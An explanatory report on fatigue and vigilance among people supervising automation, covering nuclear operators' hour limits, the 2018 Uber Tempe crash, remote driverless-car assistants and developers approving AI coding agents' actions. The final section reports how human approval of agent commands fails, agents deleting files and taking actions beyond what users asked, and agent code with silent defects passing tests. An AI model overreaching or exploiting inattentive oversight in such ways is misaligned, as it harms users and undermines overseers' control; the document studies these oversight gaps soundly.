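A plant may waive the limits for an individual if a manager decides the work is necessary to prevent or deal with a threat to safety, or to keep the site secure. A supervisor must assess the person face to face no more than four hours before the extra work starts, and the plant must record its reasons (eCFR). If the supervisor expects the person to become fatigued, the plant must refuse the waiver or set conditions on the work, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue*.

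An operator can also declare that she is too tired to work safely. The plant must then take her off the work immediately, unless other rules require someone at her post. In that case, the plant must arrange relief, and she may have to stay at the panel until a colleague arrives.

Plants must also assess people who show signs of fatigue on duty, and in some cases after accidents. The assessor has to consider recent sleep, fatigue built up over several days and the time of day, and must not declare someone fit just because their hours were legal. This sensible safeguard works only if someone notices the fatigue or speaks up. Operators may also misjudge their own alertness, as NASA's pilots did, and at Peach Bottom the supervisors who should have noticed contributed to the problem.

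The NRC reports that plants have granted few waivers and that the number has fallen since 2009, which it considers proof that the limits work. The figures suggest that plants can staff their rosters safely without routinely exceeding the limits, which the earlier guidelines did not achieve. They are weaker evidence about fatigue, because they don't count people who were tired despite working legal hours, as many air traffic controllers were.

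### The changes proposed in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations and to finish within 18 months, a deadline described in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The resulting proposal on fatigue is part of a much larger package, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), published on 26 June. It would keep the ordinary limits and make three changes:

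- If a storm, an epidemic or damaged infrastructure forces staff to stay on site, the plant could replace the usual limits with alternative controls for up to 60 days.
- Plants would no longer send the NRC annual figures on waivers and fatigue, though they would keep the records for inspectors.
- More plants could assess people for fatigue by video, with a trained colleague in the room.

The exception for staff confined to the site follows the pandemic exemptions of 2020. These allowed up to 86 hours a week, including 12-hour shifts 14 days in a row, according to ABC News' *US allowing longer shifts at nuclear plants in pandemic*. The industry wanted to use two large crews instead of five or six, so that fewer people would mix and infect one another. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the idea "alarming" and doubted that having people work 14 days straight was the best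 way to limit infection.

Supporters of the 2026 proposal have a reasonable case for the exception. If nobody can reach the plant, the people inside have to run it, and one set of controls agreed in advance may protect them better than dozens of hurried waivers. Pillsbury, a law firm that advises the industry, expects the wider changes to fitness-for-duty rules to cut paperwork and improve checks on workers. But sixty days is a long time to work such hours, even without a commute, and the NRC cites precedent and reduced burden to justify the exception, not measurements of how alert operators were in 2020.

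The case for ending the annual reports is weaker. The NRC argues that it no longer needs them because the number of waivers has fallen, but without them it would be slower to notice if the number rose again. Inspectors could still ask for the records but may have less time to do so. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high staff losses at the agency and a budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more jobs. Public criticism of the June package has mostly been about other issues. The Union of Concerned Scientists said the package would "dramatically weaken" protection against terrorist attacks, according to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026).

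The fatigue changes still appear to be pending as of early October 2026. FedScoop reports that the NRC described a different rule, on reusing test data from the military and the Energy Department, as its first major change to reactor regulations under the order.

A separate proposal from May 2026 would let the owners of some very small reactors design their own fitness-for-duty programmes, including their fatigue rules. According to Pillsbury, owners would have to show either that radiation doses would stay below a set level after an accident begins without any operator action, or that no credible human error could push doses above that level. The argument is that a tired operator can do little harm at such a plant. But these plants may also have few staff and extensive automation, so their operators could have even less to do and fewer colleagues to notice if they fell asleep.

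### What hour limits cannot do

Limits on working hours give operators time to sleep but do not ensure that they sleep. The limits apply only to work for the plant, so an operator with a second job or a new baby can comply with them and still arrive exhausted.

The limits on working hours do little about time on task or passive fatigue. The rule sets no maximum for continuous time at the panel. Plants must count breaks as working time unless the operator has a real chance to sleep during them. An operator who slept well can therefore work a quiet night shift within the law and still stop noticing what she writes in the log.

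The nuclear operators whom Mumaw and colleagues studied actively monitored the plant rather than just waiting for alarms. They set temporary alarms for early warning about readings that worried them, and left a chart recorder's door open as a reminder to keep checking it. Such habits turn passive watching into a series of small tasks. Mumaw's group described good practice but did not test whether crews that use it miss fewer faults.

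There is even less evidence on logged rounds and varied tasks. Alternating panel work with rounds should help against both boredom and drowsiness, since operators get up and walk round the plant, where they can notice things the instruments don't show. But a qualified person has to stay at the controls. Keeping a log might hold that person's attention better if they had to record the change since the last reading and its likely cause. In the chemical plant, this would have drawn attention to the second valve as it opened.

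Plants could test these ideas fairly cheaply, because operators already train in full-size simulators. Some crews could work a quiet night shift with one slowly developing fault instead of the usual series of emergencies. Researchers could randomly assign these crews to ordinary logging, logging with explanations, or regular swaps between the panel and other work, and compare how long each group took to find the fault.

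Checks by colleagues are probably the remedy most likely to fail. Crew members work the same shifts for months, so they are sleepy at the same hours and reluctant to report one another. At Peach Bottom, this made the extra people in the room almost useless as a safeguard. Unannounced night visits by someone from outside the crew would be a more independent check, but managers would have to act on what the visitor sees, since the inspector's visit in 1985 did not stop the sleeping.

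## Test drivers of automated vehicles: the 2018 Tempe crash and what changed

In early 2018, Uber's test drivers in Arizona each sat alone at the wheel while experimental software drove, with a few seconds to act if it failed. A nuclear operator who misses a warning usually has colleagues and automatic shutdown systems as backup, but these drivers had neither. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents.

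### What the car detected

The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road when its sensors detected the pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "other" and "vehicle" |
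| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | "Other" again, now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds off braking |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a marked crossing, although its operators told investigators that they often encountered people doing this.

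Uber had programmed the one-second delay before braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. If the software could not prevent a collision within its braking limit, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

Simple mechanics show how little time was left. A car moving at speed v that brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. It would cover that distance without braking in v/2a seconds, so:

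latest time to start braking = v / 2a

To stop from 43 mph (19.3 metres per second), the car had to start braking at least 1.4 seconds before impact at the software's limit of 7 m/s², or 1.1 seconds before impact at its full braking power of about 9 m/s². The software recognised the emergency too late to stop the car within that limit. Full braking might just have been enough, if we ignore the short time brakes take to build up force.

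The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. It did this because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's system off and the software's own braking restricted, Uber relied on the operator in the situations that the software handled worst.

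### Where the operator was looking

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The cabin camera recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap before the crash. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The last glance lasted from about six seconds to about one second before the impact. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using a tablet on which operators noted unusual events, but its data showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes.

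The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, when the pedestrian was about 243 feet ahead and in plain view. The Board estimated that the operator then had 1.9 seconds to start braking, apparently by subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car takes to stop. That seems slightly too short, because a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time. The formula above gives nearly three seconds. On either estimate, anyone who looks away for longer than about three seconds at that speed can fail to see a pedestrian in time to stop.

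Sleep loss and time on task explain little about the crash. The operator had finished her previous shift in the early hours, had time for about seven hours' sleep, drove to Tucson and back to see her family, and started work at 7:30 p.m. The Board found no evidence that she was fatigued. The car had been on public roads for 39 minutes, and the operator's 26.5-second look down came about 15 minutes into that time, so a break every half-hour would not have prevented it.

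Monotony better explains the operator's distraction. The test route was an 11.2-mile loop she had already completed 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. The National Transportation Safety Board called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and her experience would have encouraged it. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with the software in control. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car, which an operator can seldom prevent by watching the road ahead.

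But she set up her phone before the drive began, so her inattention that evening did not develop gradually while the software drove. She may have expected to be bored, or thought that nobody would check. These explanations call for different remedies, such as showing operators how the software fails, giving them more to do, or enforcing the ban on phones.

### How Uber supervised its operators

Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. The driver watched the road, ready to take over, while a second person sat alongside and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, who recorded events on a tablet. The company said the tablet had simplified the work and the change let it run more cars. At the time of the crash, Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, still used two people (Fortune, 2019).

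The tablet made note-taking easier, but the sole operator now had to take her eyes off the road to use it. Uber told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, which should have made phone use difficult. Enforcement depended on managers reviewing recordings from the cabin camera, which they did infrequently, usually after someone had reported a colleague. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the crash, who had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

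Regular checks would have been cheap. Uber had 254 operators in Tempe, so a supervisor who watched five minutes of video of each one every week would have spent about 21 hours on it. If an operator watched television on one trip in ten, and a five-minute sample from such a trip was enough to reveal it, the chance of catching her within ten weeks would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

The larger benefit might be that operators who knew about the checks would leave their phones alone.

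### The Board's findings and the criminal case

The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing operators weakly and failing to address their complacency, and traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving unit had no safety division, no safety plan and no fatigue policy beyond a memo reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home without punishment. The Board also found that the pedestrian had crossed unsafely, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

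The Board concluded that insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department also contributed to the crash. The state did not require companies to apply before testing with someone in the car, and this had not changed by the time of the Board's report. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) invited companies to submit reports on their own safety but did not require or evaluate them. Sixteen companies had submitted one, while California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator. The Board asked NHTSA to make the reports compulsory and to check whether each company monitored its operators properly. It asked Arizona to let companies test only after their plans for dealing with operator inattention had been approved.

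Arizona prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020 but did not charge Uber. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, in Pittsburgh.

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
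| Longest time driving | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat |
| Compulsory break | After 4.5 hours | After 2 hours |
| Cabin camera | Managers rarely watched the recordings | A chime sounds after several seconds looking away, and a supervisor gets a report |
| Top speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off while the software drove | On |
| Software's response to an emergency | Waited one second | Brakes at once, even if only to soften the impact |

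Uber also created a separate safety department, trained operators in managing fatigue and distraction, and had each of them sign the rule on phone use. The new two-hour limit is the same as the usual limit for air traffic controllers, but it would have made no difference in Tempe, where the crash happened well within the first hour.

The engineering changes probably mattered more than the changes to the rosters. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time, although a company's simulation of a crash it has already studied is a lenient test. Lower speed helps whatever the software does, because a driver who brakes fully at 25 mph can start as late as 0.6 seconds before impact and still stop in time, compared with 1.1 seconds at 43 mph. Uber changed so much at once that nobody could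 tell from its later safety record which measure worked.

### The case for a second person

A second operator can spot hazards that the driver misses and take notes so that the driver doesn't have to look at a tablet. Having someone else in the car may also discourage the driver from watching television. But two people on a dull route will probably talk, and each may assume that the other is watching the road.

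How much the extra pair of eyes adds depends on whether the two people's lapses coincide. If each looks away for a share m of the time, and r is the correlation between their lapses, then:

share of time when neither is watching = m² + r × m(1 − m)

Suppose two operators each look away as often as the operator in Tempe did, 34% of the time. If their lapses are independent (r = 0), nobody is watching 12% of the time. If the correlation is 0.5, perhaps because they chat or get bored on the same stretches of road, the figure is 23%. If they always look away together, it is 34%, the same as with one operator.

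A colleague in the passenger seat also normally has to warn the driver instead of braking herself. If the warning and the driver's response took two seconds, the colleague would have had less than a second to notice the pedestrian in Tempe after the car left the curve. She would be more useful with hazards that develop slowly. In Tempe, her presence would probably have helped most by discouraging the driver from streaming a television show for 39 minutes. The Board similarly described the second operator as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities.

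Evidence from other jobs is mixed on whether a second person helps. The second reader of a mammogram finds cancers that the first one missed, but the two work separately. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, crew members in the same control room fell asleep together. A test car is more like the control room because the two people sit together, although a colleague would find it hard to miss the driver dozing off.

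The Board based its argument for two operators on reasoning about redundancy, not on a comparison of crews. Uber could have compared how often drivers looked away on the same routes before and after it removed the second person, because its cabin cameras were in use in both periods. The comparison would have been imperfect because the software was also improving, but distraction, unlike fatal crashes, is common enough to measure.

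Uber's old arrangement also made weak use of a second person, because that person had a laptop to look at. After the crash, Uber made the person in the driver's seat responsible only for watching the road and taking over. The second person took notes and served as a second monitor, and the company trained the pair to communicate. This resembles the division between a pilot flying and a pilot monitoring, and it addresses the objection about unclear responsibility better than simply adding a person would.

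Pennsylvania adopted new guidance in July 2018, partly in response to the crash. Under it, companies that want to test at more than 25 mph need either two operators or one with enhanced training. Although the scheme was voluntary, all six companies testing in the state had obtained permits by the time of the Board's report, and all used two operators.

### Cameras and alerts

A camera costs less than a colleague and won't distract the operator with conversation, but its alerts have to come early enough to help. The operator's last look down in Tempe began six seconds before the impact. A chime after three seconds would have left her about two seconds to look up, see the pedestrian and brake, while a chime after five would have been too late. The system's reports to supervisors may matter more than the chime. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down for at least three seconds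 seven times, so a system like Uber's later one could have alerted supervisors to a problem long before that night.

Carmakers have generally tolerated longer lapses of attention from ordinary drivers. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared systems on sale around 2017, which steered and controlled speed but required the driver to keep watching. Most measured attention indirectly, for example by checking whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, and only General Motors used a camera facing the driver. Tesla's warnings escalated from a flashing border on the display to repeated beeps. About 30 seconds after the first warning, the system slowed the car and disabled automatic steering for the rest of the drive. At 45 mph, a car covers nearly 2,000 feet in that time. These warnings can stop a driver from ignoring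 the road for a whole journey, but they do little about a five-second lapse.

A driver can also look at the road without noticing what is on it. Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, tried to measure this in Sydney. Seven people took turns acting as the test driver, for 25 laps in total. An infrared camera tracked which way each person's head was facing, and software compared this with the positions of vehicles and pedestrians the car detected at a busy junction. The software rated attention as low on 10 laps and regular on 15. The researchers also report that people paid less attention as they got used to the car.

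This idea is appealing because it takes account of what there was to see. But the software sorted the laps into two groups by similarity, so "low" means only lower than the rest, and the researchers did not test whether people in the low group missed more hazards. The system also measured only how far the head turned left or right, so it might have missed someone looking down at a phone.

Monitoring operators may become more important as the software improves. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its operator catches 99% of them. The operator then misses one error every 100,000 miles. If engineers make the car ten times as reliable but the operator relaxes and catches only 85% of errors, the operator misses one about every 67,000 miles. Improving the software could therefore make testing more dangerous for a while, unless the company also monitored its operators.

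### Waymo's fatigue programme

Uber had no real fatigue policy before the crash. Waymo, Google's sister company, had a fatigue programme for its test drivers by 2020 and later published a more detailed one. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) sets out how a company can prevent, monitor and reduce fatigue during road tests. It adapts the kind of fatigue risk management system some airlines use to people who watch a car drive itself. Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) reported that Waymo was urging the rest of the industry to adopt a similar programme.

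CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022) lists its five parts. The right-hand column is an interpretation of the problem each part addresses.

| Part of the programme | Problem it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| Continued education | Drivers who do not know how to prevent or recognise fatigue |
| Awareness and reporting | Drivers who notice that they are tired but say nothing |
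| Real-time vigilance assessment | Drivers who do not notice |
| Supplemental engagement | Passive fatigue |
| Adaptive scheduling | Sleep-related fatigue and long spells at the wheel |

The list is broader than most rules in other industries, such as the American limits on nuclear operators' hours. A company can therefore match its response to the cause, for example by giving a bored driver something to do and sending a sleepy one home. Francesca Favaro, who led the work, told Axios that cameras can help but technology alone is not the solution.

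Giving drivers more to do can also distract them. The Board criticised Uber's single-operator arrangement partly because the tablet drew the driver's eyes from the road. A spoken task would be safer than one on a screen. Extra mental tasks kept people more alert in the South African steering experiment, but the participants were steering by hand, not supervising an automated system.

An experiment on a German test track gives some support to the worry about boredom. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, recorded the brain activity of 23 people during three 17-minute rides. In one ride, they drove by hand. In another, the car drove and they had to watch it constantly in case it failed. In the third, the car drove and they were told it would warn them if they needed to take over. People reported less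 mental effort and more sleepiness when they could wait for a warning than when they drove by hand, and the brain recordings were consistent with their reports.

Only the ride with constant supervision resembles a test driver's job, and on that ride the researchers found no difference in mental workload from driving by hand. This suggests that clear responsibility for watching keeps people mentally busy, at least for 17 minutes. But the participants were new to automated cars, and a test driver on her 74th lap of the same loop may respond quite differently.

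Waymo is describing its own programme and has an interest in presenting its tests as safe. A programme can be well designed on paper without making drivers more alert. Waymo could test this by introducing the extra tasks or the new schedules at randomly chosen depots first, then comparing how often drivers at those depots and the others look away and how quickly they take over.

Even a successful fatigue programme might not prevent another crash like the one in Tempe, because the operator there was following a television show and was not short of sleep. Of the five parts, real-time assessment would have been the most likely to detect the problem, if it checked for distraction as well as drowsiness.

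### Remote assistants for driverless cars

The surest way to prevent lapses of attention by test drivers is to build cars that don't need them. Cabrall and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of the influential studies they surveyed recommended avoiding the supervisor's role, whereas around 70% or more recommended supporting the supervisor's thinking or making better use of information from her surroundings. These figures count recommendations, so they do not show which approach works best. By 2022, Waymo was running a commercial taxi service in parts of Arizona and California with cars designed not to rely on human intervention, although it still used test drivers during development.

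People still help these cars from a distance. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the software makes every driving decision, and a remote assistant can help it but cannot drive the car. An assistant who responds to requests doesn't have to watch for rare faults, so the vigilance decrement should affect her less than it affects a test driver. But she can help only if the car detects that it needs help. Uber's software detected the emergency in Tempe 1.2 seconds before the impact, far too late for a remote assistant to help. Because the assistant does not replace the test driver, a company that removes the driver has to show that the car is safe without one.

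The number of cars per assistant determines whether the job is dull or overwhelming. If each of N cars asks for help q times an hour, and each request takes s minutes, then:

share of time busy = N × q × s / 60

If requests arrive at random and vary in length in the way that simple queueing theory assumes, a car waits on average for:

waiting time = s × (share busy) / (1 − share busy)

The table is only an illustration, based on the assumption that each car sends a request for help once every two hours and that a request takes one minute on average.

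| Cars per assistant | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 12 seconds |
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 100 | 83% | 5 minutes |

With 20 cars, the assistant spends most of her shift waiting and may suffer from passive fatigue. With 100, passengers wait in stationary cars, which gives her a reason to hurry her answers. If five assistants share 500 cars as a team, each is still busy 83% of the time, but passengers' average wait falls from five minutes to about 45 seconds because each request goes to whoever is free. Breaks are also easier to arrange in a team because no car depends on a particular person. A limit on cars per assistant would therefore make little sense unless it accounted for the size of the team and how often the cars request help.

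These averages assume that requests are independent. A storm or a power cut that switches off traffic lights could cause hundreds of cars to request help at once, after hours of little activity. A company needs reserve staff for such moments, and cars that can stop somewhere safe while they wait.

State rules at the time of the Board's report dealt with parts of this problem. California required companies to monitor the status of driverless test cars remotely and continuously, and Arizona required them to state that such cars could reach a reasonably safe condition, such as a complete stop, if the system failed. Pennsylvania did not allow driverless cars on public roads. Someone who monitors many reliable cars for a whole shift, rather than answering requests, is in much the same position as the operator in the chemical plant and needs similar breaks, relief and limits on night work.

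## Developers who approve an AI agent's actions

A developer who uses an AI coding agent works somewhat like a remote assistant for driverless cars, since both supervise a machine that runs by itself and stops when it needs an answer. Before the agent edits a file or runs a command, it often displays an approval prompt, where the developer can allow or refuse the action. Approval fatigue is the habit of approving prompts with little scrutiny after seeing many of them. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, cited approval fatigue as a reason for handing most approvals to software.

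### How prompts differ from a radar watch

A developer can approve an agent's prompt without taking in what it means, much as an airport screener can look at a bag too briefly. She can't overlook the prompt itself, because the agent waits until she answers. A radar operator, by contrast, had to notice signals without being alerted to them.

Unlike a baggage screener, whose job is to inspect bags, the developer is trying to finish a piece of software. Every prompt interrupts her, refusing one delays her own project, and approving one almost always turns out fine. Boredom is a smaller part of the problem. Her situation is close to that of the people in the experiments on automation complacency, who neglected the gauges because they had other tasks to do.

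Approval prompts often give developers little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Of the 290 reports it analyses of agents damaging files, 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (a few reports had both problems). These reports can't show how often prompts work, because nobody files a report when a user refuses a bad command.

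Developers seem to treat an agent's actions as less important than its code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, so warning people about incidents may not help much. However, heavy users may hear about more incidents and also see more approval prompts, which could explain the difference.

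### What the approval rate shows

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe commands but takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself that users aren't reading prompts carefully. If one prompt in a hundred deserves a refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Anthropic also compares prompts with plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before starting. Users reject 39% of plans. They may well read plans more carefully, but plans also give them more to disagree with. A developer might reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, but few people have a preference about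 how an agent lists the files in a folder.

By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without an approval prompt, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. These users have stopped reviewing the agent's actions, which is a different problem from reviewing them while tired.

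*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that developers may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so their approval should not count as consent to similar actions in future.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure how many dangerous commands people catch. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) decides instead of the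 user.

Testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The published comparisons between the testers and the classifier are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (second row), or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, the combined detection rate would have been 89.6%, barely better than the classifier alone. A person who saw fewer prompts might do better.

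Testers who were shown the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who were shown it after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed level regardless of when the command appeared.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and what looks like a vigilance decrement may not be one. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the position of the command at random. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Suppose 60% of testers are careful and refuse a quarter of dangerous commands, while the other 40% are hurried and refuse 5%. Early in the session, the group refuses 17%. If only hurried testers get through 50 prompts before the dangerous one appears, the later figure is 5%, although nobody's behaviour has changed. To rule this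 out, the vendor would have had to assign the position in advance and account for everyone who finished before reaching it.

Even if the whole decline is real, it explains little of the failure. If all the testers had done as well as the early group, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, while the classifier blocked 937. The study did not test breaks or rotation, but on these figures, testers would still have approved five in six dangerous commands even if breaks had restored them completely.

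The testers' poor performance from the start is harder to explain. Anthropic does not report how often they refused harmless commands, and without that false-alarm rate nobody can tell whether they failed to notice harmful commands or were reluctant to refuse them. As a rough guide, if they refused 3% of harmless prompts, about the share of all prompts that real users refuse, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8, compared with 2.6 for the tired operator in the first section's example. People who read only a few of the prompts would score about that low, however well they understood the ones they read.

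The testers also had less to lose than most developers. The code and data weren't theirs, and the vendor was paying them to finish a task. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete her own work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The study also served a commercial purpose, since Anthropic published it in the announcement that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers. None of this easily explains a gap as wide as that between 13.6% and 89%, but the exact figures need an independent repeat. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts in his comment *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant confirmation does not make people safe. He asks for independent verification of the company's wider security claims and points out that the classifier still missed 11%.

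### When people know that threats are coming

People catch far more threats when they expect them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. In over 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, roughly five times the share caught in Anthropic's study.

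About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew their task was to find them. Given the prevalence effect, players in those conditions would be expected to catch a larger share of threats but also raise more false alarms. Players blocked one harmless command, which deletes old build files, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Since the two sets of commands also differed, we can't tell from the game how much of the gap comes from expectation.

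The game is more useful for showing which threats people miss. Players approved 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk, but 35% of commands that read files outside the agent's task, such as stored passwords. They did worst on `npm run analyze`, which runs a script saved in the project. They approved it 65% of the time, although a log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside address. More time might help, but so would a prompt that showed what the command does instead of its name.

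Misses fell over the first few commands and then rose towards the end of a run, whether players got through many commands or few. If the number of prompts were tiring players, misses should rise at about the same count in every group. Rushing as the clock runs out explains the pattern at least as well as fatigue does. scalex.dev acknowledges that possibility, and that a short game is not an academic study.

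A controlled experiment with people who were not developers found no advantage for automated review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and making purchases. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a model reviewed the actions for a second group, and a third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

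The group with rules blocked the fewest overreaches, about 40%. That was 20 percentage points lower than the people who approved each action and 14.5 lower than the automated review. Case-by-case approval did about six points better than the software, too small a gap to mean much in a study of this size. But the people approving each action did very differently from Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of them bad, so they had little time to tire and good reason to check carefully.

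Results from Yan's third group also cast doubt on the idea that people examine prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still answered about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but they approved more of the overreaches. A person approved 133 of the 148 overreaches that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically. Perhaps people who had written a rule assumed that any action they were asked to approve already fell within it. The groups differed in several ways at once, so this is only a guess.

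### How people review an agent's finished work

Many developers prefer to let the agent finish and check the result. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Few watched the agent as it worked. They put effort into instructions and plans beforehand, and into review afterwards, where they relied on four shortcuts:

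- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these practices as necessary adaptations to more code than anyone could read in full. Not every developer used them all the time, and one said he approved every line. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company, and most gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. Agents now work much longer without stopping, so developers' reasons for not watching may have changed.

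*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested the second shortcut. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the agent's code was meant to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds.

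Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a result. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 they missed. The table shows that they had been active.

| What participants did | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
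| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more in other ways. The biggest drop came between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In the billing task, rerunning the example would not reveal the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would. More alertness would not have helped someone who didn't think of that test. Skilled programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, compared with 17% for beginners, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom did.

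Participants also improved during the session, from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, but their confidence hardly changed. Between the two halves, they saw how their earlier solutions had performed. The improvement fits the older finding that feedback helps people keep watch, though practice may explain some of it.

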